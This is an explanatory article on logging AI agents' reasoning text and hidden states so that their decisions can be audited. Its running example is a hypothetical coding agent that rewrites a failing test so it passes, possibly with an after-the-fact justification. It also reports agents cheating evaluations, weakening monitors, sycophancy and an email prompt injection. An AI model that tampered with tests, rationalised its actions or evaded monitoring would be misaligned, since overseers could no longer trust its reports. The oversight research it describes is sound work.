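# Logging AI agents' chains of thought and hidden states to audit their reasoning

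## Agents, chains of thought and hidden states

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, searching the web or editing files, with little human direction between actions. Most agents today write out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work. This text is the agent's chain of thought. The model also computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, for every word or piece of a word it processes. An organisation that runs agents can store the chains of thought and measurements of the hidden states to help people find out why an agent did something odd or harmful.

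Logging is needed because the way people use these systems has changed. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the older arrangement, in which a human operator watched the assistant work and could reconstruct a decision from memory. An autonomous agent is triggered by an event, finishes in seconds and hands the result to another program. Nobody watches it reason, so the only record of its reasoning is whatever the infrastructure happened to store. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the related point that an agent can take several consequential actions before any human notices.

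### A failing test

Suppose a subscription company has a function that counts the days in a billing period. A test, a small program that checks the function against a known answer, expects 31 days for 1 January to 31 January. The function returns 30, so the test fails, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the failing test.

An agent consists of a language model, which only takes in and produces text, and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffolding. This software assembles the model's input and carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents follow much the same loop.

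The harness first builds a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the working directory and the agent's permissions, and finally the developer's request. Software then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words and word fragments from the model's fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

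The model first generates reasoning text about checking how the test fails before changing anything. It then generates a tool call to run the tests, which is a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and arguments, and stops. The harness runs the command, appends the result ("expected 31, got 30") to the prompt, and queries the model again. The model generates more reasoning: the function leaves out the last day, but billing periods usually end the day before renewal, so the test must be out of date. It then issues a tool call that changes 31 to 30 in the test file and reruns the tests. They all pass, and the model ends the run with a message telling the developer that the test held an old value, which it has corrected.

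All of this is in one long token sequence, and only markers separate its parts. OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the format that gpt-oss uses, describes three channels for the model's messages: analysis for the chain of thought, commentary for most tool calls, and final for what the user should see. The programmer Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, stresses that reasoning is the same kind of text as the answer, and that developers have trained the model to put it in a different place. This training does not always work. Ronacher reports that some older models, with their reasoning switched off, wrote their thoughts into a command-line tool, so anyone who kept only the official reasoning channel would have missed them.

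Two explanations fit the billing run equally well. The agent's reasoning about renewal dates may have led to the edit, or the agent may have changed one number because that was the shortest way to a passing test and added the remarks about renewal dates afterwards to justify it. The commands, the edited file and the closing message would be the same either way. Some real cases are easier to interpret. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat an evaluation by skipping unit tests, but an investigator cannot count on finding a plan written so plainly.

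### Inside one token

At one point in the billing run, the model has produced "so the test must be" but not yet the next word.

Software looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for the latest token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the vector and adds it. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) clearly explains what a layer does in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. From each token's vector, the layer computes a query (roughly, what information would be relevant to the token), a key (what information the token can provide) and a value (the information itself). The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, converts the matches into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. This step, called self-attention,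 is the only one that mixes information between tokens. It allows the "31" and "30" in the tool result to affect a word that comes two hundred tokens later. The layer then transforms each token's vector separately.

The token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state there, and the vector's length depends on the model. The figures in the table below come from OpenAI's model card, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and, for Meta's Llama 70B, the list of test models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). The last column is the product of the other two.

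| Model | Layers | Numbers in one hidden state | Numbers per token, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 2,880 | 103,680 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 437,248 |
| Llama 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 655,360 |

(The DeepSeek figure is a minimum, since that model passes several parallel streams between its layers instead of one.) A single number in such a vector rarely means much on its own. Researchers learn more from a projection or a probe. A projection is a short list of numbers computed from the vector, such as how far it points along a chosen direction. A probe is a small classifier that they train to predict some property from the vector.

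The hidden state at the last layer produces the next token. The model multiplies it by a large matrix to get one score z for every entry in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

After "so the test must be", the probabilities might be 0.55 for "out", 0.25 for "wrong", 0.04 for "right" and a tiny probability for each other token. The software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the new token. If it had drawn "right", the agent might have repaired the function and left the test alone. The same model can therefore produce different reasoning and a different edit when asked the same question the next day, and an auditor can tell which run took place only from the stored tokens.

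### What passes from one token to the next

Earlier computation reaches later computation by two routes. One is the written token, which carries at most 17.6 bits because it is chosen from a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The other is the KV cache, where the software stores the keys and values of past tokens to avoid computing them again. The cache can carry much more. The dimensions in its model card imply that gpt-oss-120b adds 36,864 numbers to the cache for each token, although in half of its layers a later token can look back only 128 positions.

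*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) puts both routes into one formula. Write x(t) for the token at step t, C(t) for the cache after that step and o(t) for the last layer's hidden state. Then

(C(t), o(t)) = f(C(t−1), x(t)),

and o(t) gives the probabilities for x(t+1). Each step thus takes in one written token and everything in the cache.

A layer can read from the cache only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens. Early layers therefore cannot use what late layers computed for those tokens, even though the results are already in memory. The blogger nostalgebraist explains this restriction in *information flow in transformers* by treating each layer as a block of memory with one cell per token. Information that travels through the cache can only move to higher layers, so in gpt-oss-120b it reaches the top after at most 36 layers, however many tokens have gone by. It can return to the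 bottom for further processing only through a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its case for reading chains of thought on this fact. A long series of dependent steps must at some point pass through the text, because the network has nowhere else to put the intermediate results.

A short series of steps need not be written out. While processing the tool result, the model could plausibly infer within its layers that changing one number would make the test pass, before it has written any reasoning about billing periods. The cache would carry that inference forward, and the paragraph the model then writes could be a consequence of it.

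An ordinary transformer computes the cache from the tokens using fixed weights, so the cache is not a separate source of facts about the run. Anyone with the same weights and the exact token sequence can run the model over that sequence again and recover the hidden states, apart from small numerical differences. However, a person who only reads the text may not learn what was in those states.

### Logging, monitoring and auditing

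Logging means storing a record of a run, which for the billing run would include the token sequence, the tool calls and results, and the versions of the model and the harness. Monitoring means reading a run to flag misconduct or error, usually in time for someone to intervene. A monitor might detect that an agent told to fix a failing test was about to rewrite the test, and hold the tool call until the developer had approved it. Auditing means establishing afterwards what happened and why. In the billing example, an audit would begin three months later, when the company discovers that it has billed every customer for one day too few.

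Chan and colleagues likewise treat real-time monitoring and activity logging as separate measures, and computer security has long distinguished keeping records from examining them. *Audit Trails*, a chapter of the security handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an audit trail as a series of records of computer events, and auditing as review and analysis. Under one definition in NIST's *audit trail* entry, the trail must be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events from start to result. A plain list of the agent's commands would meet that standard for the billing run. It would show who changed the test file, when, and to what, but it would be consistent with both accounts of the reason.

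Ezell and colleagues want investigators to find the causes of incidents, which they sort into faults in how developers built the system, circumstances of its use (such as a web page with malicious instructions), and errors in the agent's handling of the task. They recommend that developers and deployers retain activity logs and other material for investigators to request. They also point out that existing databases of AI incidents are voluntary and so usually lack sensitive items such as the chain of thought. An audit in this sense examines a single run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word for an outside examination of a company's safety and security practices and of the claims it makes about them.

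### The proposal and its two doubts

The strongest version of the proposal is to keep all of an agent's reasoning text and measurements of its hidden states, and to mark the steps at which reasoning turned into justification. Parts of it already exist. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues apply a probe at every token the model generates to plot how the probability of some property changes during the reasoning. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) describes a procedure for agents called latent-state auditing. It takes runs from existing evaluations and finds the points at which the agent chose an action. At each point, it extracts a hidden state, has a second model describe that state in words, and sorts the descriptions into risk categories.

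For the billing run, an auditor would want to plot the probability that the agent will end up editing the test instead of the function. If the probability was 0.5 after the tool result and rose as the model worked through the renewal rule, the reasoning probably helped determine the choice. If it had already reached 0.97 at "got 30", the model had settled on its choice before working through the rule, and the auditor would have grounds to ask whether the reasoning was a rationalisation.

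*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents that covers the action the model proposed, the verdict of any automatic safeguard, the human approval and the command that ran. It deliberately leaves out the chain of thought, on the grounds that reasoning traces vary between providers and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging them. Variation between versions is a good reason not to build a standard log format around reasoning text, but it matters less in the audit of one run, where only the text from that run is relevant. Without the chain of thought, the recorder would capture the change from 31 to 30 in full detail but not the renewal rule.

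A more serious objection is that the text may not include the real reason for an action. Korbak and colleagues, who favour reading chains of thought, call them "incomplete representations" of the reasoning behind an output. They distinguish tasks that a model can do only by writing out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to write it out. The billing test is surely easy enough to do without written reasoning. The agent therefore didn't have to write down its real reason for the edit, and a harmless-looking paragraph is weak evidence that the reason was harmless.

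Hidden states are attractive because they do not depend on what the model writes, but measurements of them may also miss the cause of its behavior. Korbak and colleagues note that the activations at one layer, like the text, do not represent the whole process behind a prediction. What a record contains also depends on choices made before the run. The main experiments in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* read only the twentieth layer, at the final token before each decision, and they use that layer because the available description model works on it. If an investigator rebuilds the prompt from saved fields and it differs from what the agent received, an apparent signal may come from the reconstruction. A probe also measures only what its designers trained it to measure. A deception probe could correctly return a low score at every token of the billing run if the agent had deceived nobody and had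 just taken the shortest way to a passing test.

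## What a complete record of the reasoning text contains

A record of an agent run is complete if an auditor can use it to reconstruct the exact input the model received before each step and to establish what each action did outside the model. With a complete record of the billing run, an auditor could reconstruct the model's input from just before the agent changed 31 to 30 in the test, run the same model on it repeatedly, and count how often it makes the same edit.

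Ezell and colleagues ask for much the same. They define an activity log as all of an agent's inputs and outputs, and they want one for each component, including the harness's filters and parsers. Investigators would also need the system's documentation, its change logs and details of its tools. Their test case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Public advisories described the attack but did not show whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text. Ezell and colleagues do not expect an incident report to include all this, and say it could contain redacted logs instead.

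### The fields and what fails without them

The record should contain the reasoning as the model generated it, but some providers give customers only a summary. For the billing run, that might be "concluded that the test was out of date", which omits the renewal rule. Nobody can replay a run from a summary either, because the later tokens depended on the original words. Even the full text may not be enough for a replay, because the same text can often correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. The record should therefore include the token IDs too.

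Tool calls and results need the same care. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its harness does not pass all of the terminal's error messages to the model. An auditor would need both the terminal's full output and the shortened version the model received. With only the full output, the auditor would blame the agent for ignoring messages the model never received, and with only the shortened version, the auditor would miss the fault in the harness. Ezell and colleagues also want the record to include the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, which here means the test file before and after the edit.

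A complete record includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), because without it an auditor may look for the cause of an agent's behavior in the wrong place. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and nothing in the users' questions would have explained that. The record also includes the model's version, because a provider can change a model without changing its name, and a replay would then test a different system. OpenAI made such a change on 25 April 2025, with an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

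Sampling settings control how the software draws each token. The main one is the temperature T, which divides every score before the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

At a sampling temperature of 1, the word "right" had a 1 in 25 chance of following "so the test must be". A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability each word had at temperature 1 and rescales the results to add up to one, which cuts the chance of "right" to about 1 in 230. An auditor who doesn't know the temperature therefore cannot tell how likely the model was to write "right" instead. The random seed, which the software uses to generate its random draws, helps to reproduce the run.

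Each action needs a timestamp, and the clocks must agree. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes two clocks that differ by 800 milliseconds, so the combined log shows a tool returning a result before the agent called it. If the developer had also edited the test file that morning, an auditor would need the order of events to tell whose change caused the billing error.

Agents often hand part of a job to other agents. Suppose a parent agent is asked to fix a failing test and tells a sub-agent to "make the tests pass". The sub-agent's record would contain only the second wording, so an auditor would need the parent's record to see that the task had changed. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes passing a shared identifier with every request so that auditors can join records kept by different organisations. MCP,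 a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools, standardised the field names for such identifiers in its 28 July 2026 version, according to AAIF, the foundation that hosts it.

An auditor also needs any text that the harness deleted, which is easy to overlook, along with whatever replaced it and the step at which this happened. A model accepts only a limited length of input, so during a long run the harness deletes older text or replaces it with a summary. Suppose a developer begins a long session with "do not change the tests", the harness deletes that line an hour later, and the agent then changes the tests. In a transcript of the whole session, the agent would appear to have defied an instruction, even though the instruction was no longer in the model's input.

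### A sample record

The record of the billing run might begin with these settings. The details are invented. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that software computes from a file or text, and nobody can feasibly recover a long text from its hash.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run / parent run | billing-0417 / none |
| Model | gpt-oss-120b, with a hash of the weights |
| Harness | version 4.2.1 |
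| Sampling | temperature 1.0, seed 48213 |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | full text, 3,380 tokens |
| Text dropped from the input | none |

In the events below, the proxy is a program that sits between the harness and the model and copies everything they send each other. The runner executes commands.

| No. | Time | Written by | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02.110 | proxy | input | Complete prompt, ending with the request to fix the failing test |
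| 2 | 09:14:03.902 | proxy | reasoning | Check how the test fails before changing anything |
| 3 | 09:14:04.015 | proxy | tool call | Run the billing tests |
| 4 | 09:14:06.741 | runner | result | Exit code 1 (failure); expected 31, got 30 |
| 5 | 09:14:09.288 | proxy | reasoning | The function leaves out the last day, but billing periods usually end the day before renewal, so the test must be out of date |
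| 6 | 09:14:09.530 | proxy | tool call | Replace 31 with 30 in the test file and rerun |
| 7 | 09:14:12.377 | runner | result | Test file before and after; exit code 0 (success) |
| 8 | 09:14:13.046 | proxy | final message | The test held an old value, now corrected |

Entering "none" for dropped text is useful, because a blank could mean either that the harness dropped nothing or that nobody kept track. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a similar hypothetical case in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve certain emails in advance. For one email, the agent's log contains no approval, and the firm has lost the server log that might have recorded one. Zhao classes the email as undecidable rather than a violation, because someone may have approved it even though no record survives.

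The technical formats for such records are still drafts. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies fields including the agent's identity and version, the type of action and its outcome. Each entry must also state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action, because an approval logged afterwards cannot prove that anyone gave it beforehand. To protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail and allows only an optional hash of the reasoning. In an example from Sharif's earlier version, a payment agent approves a £500 transfer with a confidence of 0.97 after considering two alternatives, but an auditor cannot tell from the entry what those alternatives were. The full text can be stored separately, but an auditor would depend on someone having kept it.

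*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) includes a type of entry for the reasoning text, where it is available. One aim is to detect inconsistencies between an agent's reasoning and its actions, so an auditor needs to read both.

### The case for logging only execution

Some engineers would leave reasoning text out on principle. *Agent Observability Without Logging Chain-of-Thought* argues that logged chains of thought expose sensitive data and create "a false sense of explanation". It says operators need to know which version ran, what evidence it retrieved, what action it proposed, whether the policy allowed it, and what the tool then did. The essay recommends separate entries for the proposal, the policy decision and the execution, since a model may propose a refund that the policy blocks. Reasons would be recorded as codes from a fixed list, such as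 "policy denied".

*Your Chain-of-Thought Is a Story, Not an Audit Log* (Pan, 2026) gives an example of how a reasoning record can falsely reassure its readers. An agent writes that it checked the user's permission, looked up the policy and then acted. This account satisfies lawyers and auditors, but none of them knows whether the permission check ran.

This is a sound argument against using reasoning text as proof of execution. In the sample record, the runner's exit code is the evidence that the tests passed, and the agent's closing message adds nothing to it. But the argument does not justify discarding the text. The essay's scheme, like *Agent Flight Recorder*, would omit the renewal rule and show the billing run going from waiting for a tool to completed with no abnormal codes. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that operational logs can show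 where and when an agent failed but give little insight into why. *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason* (tianpan.co, 2026) observes that engineers usually supply the reason themselves as they debug, which doesn't help an auditor six months later. The same post warns that a logged reason may be made up.

Auditors also need the exact token sequence to replay the run or recompute its hidden states, so the text is worth keeping even for an auditor who doesn't trust it and believes that the renewal rule was an excuse.

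Rombaut and colleagues offer a substitute for reasoning text when a model writes none. They give a second copy of the model the original prompt and answer, have it generate reasoning that could connect them, and discard any version that does not fit the parts of the prompt that most influenced the answer. The result is a plausible route to the answer, but it is produced afterward, whereas reasoning text that a model writes while working is part of the run, even if misleading.

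### What reasoning text adds to a record of actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning. The suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and they are of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can identify why the behaviour changed.
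- Process evaluations use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and test whether a monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether a monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

In the billing run, the auditor wants to know why the agent made the edit, which is closer to an intervention evaluation. An outcome-property evaluation would suit the run if the question were whether the agent had tampered with the test.

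The metric is g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor clears).

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of the runs at random scores 0.25. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.72.

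In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only actions and final outputs. Giving a monitor more computation also improved its performance faster when it could read the reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation. OpenAI trained each model in that comparison only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

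The advantage varies. On Scruples, a test of whether reasoning about sycophancy is visible, monitorability was very low. OpenAI also cautions that its environments may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reuses six of the evaluations on 12 models to test whether models that readily follow instructions about how to write their reasoning are harder or easier to monitor. The relationship depends on both the instruction and the evaluation, so a single score for a model could be misleading.

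*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports findings consistent with OpenAI's earlier main result. It studies models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times per token. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. In several examples from one small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, more passes produced shorter answers that no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced them, although the reasoning still mentioned it. The paper presents these as selected illustrations, not a representative sample.

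A monitor's accuracy may come partly from the task rather than the reasoning. If most agents edit the test when they receive the billing request, a monitor that always predicts an edit will usually be right without reading the reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares the best possible monitor that reads the chain of thought with the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt, and measures the reasoning's contribution as the difference in their accuracy.

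In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI researchers kept the prompt, reasoning and answer in the model's input and asked a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitors did better when they could also read the model's reasoning about that question, and they improved less when they could read only its answer. An auditor could ask the billing agent such questions three months later, but only with a complete record and access to the same model version.

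### Keeping the record intact

The agent should not be able to write to the store that holds its record. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz separate the audit store from the agent because an agent's record of itself may be useful to its operator but cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. The store should also be append-only, so that software can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an outsider still has to trust the operator if the operator controls the append-only log.

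Hash chaining makes later changes detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a 64-character code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which each entry's hash covers the previous hash, the entry's number n and its content c:

h(n) = SHA-256(h(n−1), n, c(n)).

Suppose the chain for the billing run has three entries, and someone later rewrites the second to read "the developer confirmed that the test is out of date". The short codes below are invented.

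| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Result: expected 31, got 30 | 8d2f | 8d2f |
| 2 | Reasoning: the test must be out of date | c93b | 41e6 |
| 3 | Edit: replace 31 with 30 | 07aa | f5d0 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 41e6 for the second entry but finds c93b in the log, so the auditor knows that someone has altered the entry. If the forger replaces c93b with 41e6, the third hash no longer matches. A forger with access to the whole log can replace that hash too, and the chain then verifies. Deleting the last entry also leaves a valid, shorter chain. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of the latest hash, 07aa, that the forger could not reach. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators keep that copy in an external store.

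Hashing protects an entry only from the moment of capture, so if the harness writes something false, the hash chain preserves it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the coding harness aider omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28. They also found gaps they had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither it nor the rejection. The records of 19 out of 28 ordinary runs were missing replies rejected for this reason or one other.

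Zhao proves that stronger seals cannot reveal actions left out of a log. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. If it also sent an unapproved email without logging it, the log would be identical, down to its hashes and signatures. No check of the log alone can therefore establish that every email had approval. An auditor needs a record from another source, such as the mail server.

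In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the record. Even careful readers missed many alterations to it. When the researchers altered records in one place, the best model reader recognised about half of the alterations, and a majority of a human panel recognised 37%. The researchers then added a ledger outside the harness that logged all traffic with the model, the processes started and the files changed. On 84 runs, with comparison rules fixed in advance, checking the harness's record against this ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations. In the unaltered records, the check found no invented text, and the only omissions it reported were real ones by SWE-agent.

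The ledger has to cover both words and actions. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failing test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The test program's exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure. No comparable outside evidence exists for checking the agent's remark about renewal dates. The ledger would prove that the model produced those words just before the edit, but not that they were the reason for it.

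## What a projection of the hidden state keeps and what it discards

To find out whether the remark about renewal dates was the real reason for the billing agent's edit, an auditor can examine the hidden states. Storing all of them in full takes a lot of space, so an operator is more likely to store a projection of each one.

In the simplest case, the logging software computes

z = Wh.

Here h is the hidden state, a list of d numbers, and W is a fixed table of weights with k rows and d columns. The log stores z, a list of k numbers, where k is far smaller than d. Each number in z is a weighted sum of the numbers in h.

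Suppose hidden states had only three numbers and W kept the first two. The states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) would produce the same log entry, (2, 1). If the third number was positive when the model had worked out that the test was out of date, and negative when it had not, nobody could tell from the log which had happened.

Real projections discard most of the hidden state. A hidden state in Llama 70B has 8,192 numbers. If the projection matrix W reduces it to 64 numbers for the log, the state can change in at least 8,128 independent directions without changing the log entry, and in more if the rows of W are linearly dependent. An auditor can sometimes guess what is missing, because the numbers in real hidden states tend to vary together. But the guess is only good for typical runs, which people rarely audit.

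Whoever chooses W therefore decides, before the run, which questions about the run an auditor can answer from z. An auditor who still has the model's weights and the exact tokens can recompute the states instead. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, rebuilt a model's cache by replaying the tokens, and their monitors did almost exactly as well with the rebuilt cache as with the original. If the provider has retired the model and nobody outside has the weights, the auditor has only z.

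### Ways to choose the measurements

The simplest method is to subtract one average from another. A researcher collects hidden states from examples that have some property and from examples that lack it, and computes

w = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it).

The log entry is w·h, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the two averages in the three-number example were (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), their difference w would be (2, 0, 0), and both (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) would score 4. For the billing agent, the researcher could compare past runs in which the agent rewrote a failing test with runs in which it repaired the code. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) finds directions for concepts in much the same way, taking the hidden state just before the model answers "Tell me about" some concept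 and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The method needs few examples, but the direction also reflects anything else that differs between the two groups. If most of the rewritten tests were in Python and most of the repairs in Java, the direction would partly measure the programming language.

A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but a training procedure chooses the weights to separate the labelled examples as well as possible:

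p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples with the property and close to 0 for the others. Such probes take very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Its probes for detecting requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons performed worse as they used fewer layers, so the choice of layers also affects what an auditor can find.

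An attention probe combines many tokens into one score. It has two learned vectors: q sets how much each token counts, and v measures the evidence at that token. With h(j) for the hidden state at token j,

score = Σ exp(q·h(j)) × (v·h(j)) / Σ exp(q·h(j)).

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) first pass each hidden state through a small neural network and then add up several scores of this kind. The logging software could also store each token's weight to show which tokens influenced the probe, though not which influenced the agent.

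Directions and probes cover only properties that somebody thought of in advance and found examples for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them:

h ≈ c + a(1)f(1) + a(2)f(2) + … + a(m)f(m).

Here c is a constant vector, the f's are the features, and the a's are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any one state. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few features active. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most.

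The dictionary can still lack the concept an auditor needs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), AI agents audited a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. It did not reliably help the agents find the cause of the model's behaviour.

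Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method produces words. An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes in a hidden state and writes a description of it. In a natural language autoencoder, a second model, the reconstructor, takes only the description and tries to rebuild the state. The two train together to reduce the average of

‖h − r(description of h)‖²,

where r is the reconstructor. Nobody has to label what the hidden states contain, because a description counts as good if the state can be rebuilt from it. The team measures success as the share of the variation between states that the reconstruction recovers, and its autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. By that measure, 20–40% of the variation is lost.

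A description can also add false information. The verbalisers' descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make these less common. For example, when the model read a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but has no comparable way to check claims about what the model was computing.

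Other verbalisers, called activation oracles, answer a question about a hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that rewording the question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. A question can also suggest its own answer, so the researchers give more weight to what a verbaliser mentions unprompted.

The table shows what each method might add to the log for the failing test. The values are invented.

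| Method | Possible log entry |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | At "got 30": 4.0 along the "rewrites the test" direction |
| Linear probe | At "got 30": probability 0.62 that the agent will edit the test |
| Attention probe | For the whole run: score 1.8, with 40% of the weight on "expected 31, got 30" |
| Sparse autoencoder | At "got 30": test files 3.1, off-by-one errors 2.4, calendar dates 1.9 |
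| Activation verbaliser | At "got 30": "A test fails by one day. A small edit to make it pass probably comes next." |

The auditor might later want to know whether the agent thought the job was an exercise. The direction and the probes would not help, because nobody built them to answer that question. A feature or a description might happen to cover it, but each hidden state takes about 500 tokens of text to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so someone must choose which tokens to describe.

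### What a high probe score establishes

Suppose a probe for "this test is out of date" scores high at "got 30". The score is evidence that the property can be decoded from the hidden state. Whether the model uses that property, and whether it caused the agent to edit the test, are separate questions.

Even the claim about decoding needs a check, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. No rule of grammar helps with this control task, so a probe can only memorise the words. They then computed

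selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have done nearly as well on the real task by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

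Probes can also rely on a token's position in the reasoning. A probe meant to detect when an agent has made up its mind might only detect that a token comes late. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checks for this problem. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of thought recover the answer when the researchers copy them into another run. States from earlier positions do so more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes after shuffling the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position and removes everything else. All 50 real probes beat their controls on AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The average lead was about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen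 model. The same control would suit a probe that plots how likely the billing agent is to edit the test.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself for the part of speech. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. According to the paper, a hidden state may already contain what the control task needs, such as the identity of the word. A good control score therefore does not prove that the probe itself memorised the answers.

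The hidden states may also add little to what the auditor can learn from the transcript. Oldfield and colleagues tested this by asking models questions with two possible answers and inserting a hint or a malicious instruction. They trained monitors to detect whether the insertion had changed the answer. Some monitors used the model's internal computation from the original exchange, while others used the same model's computation from an altered copy, in which the researchers had paraphrased the text, packed it into a single message or added a system prompt.

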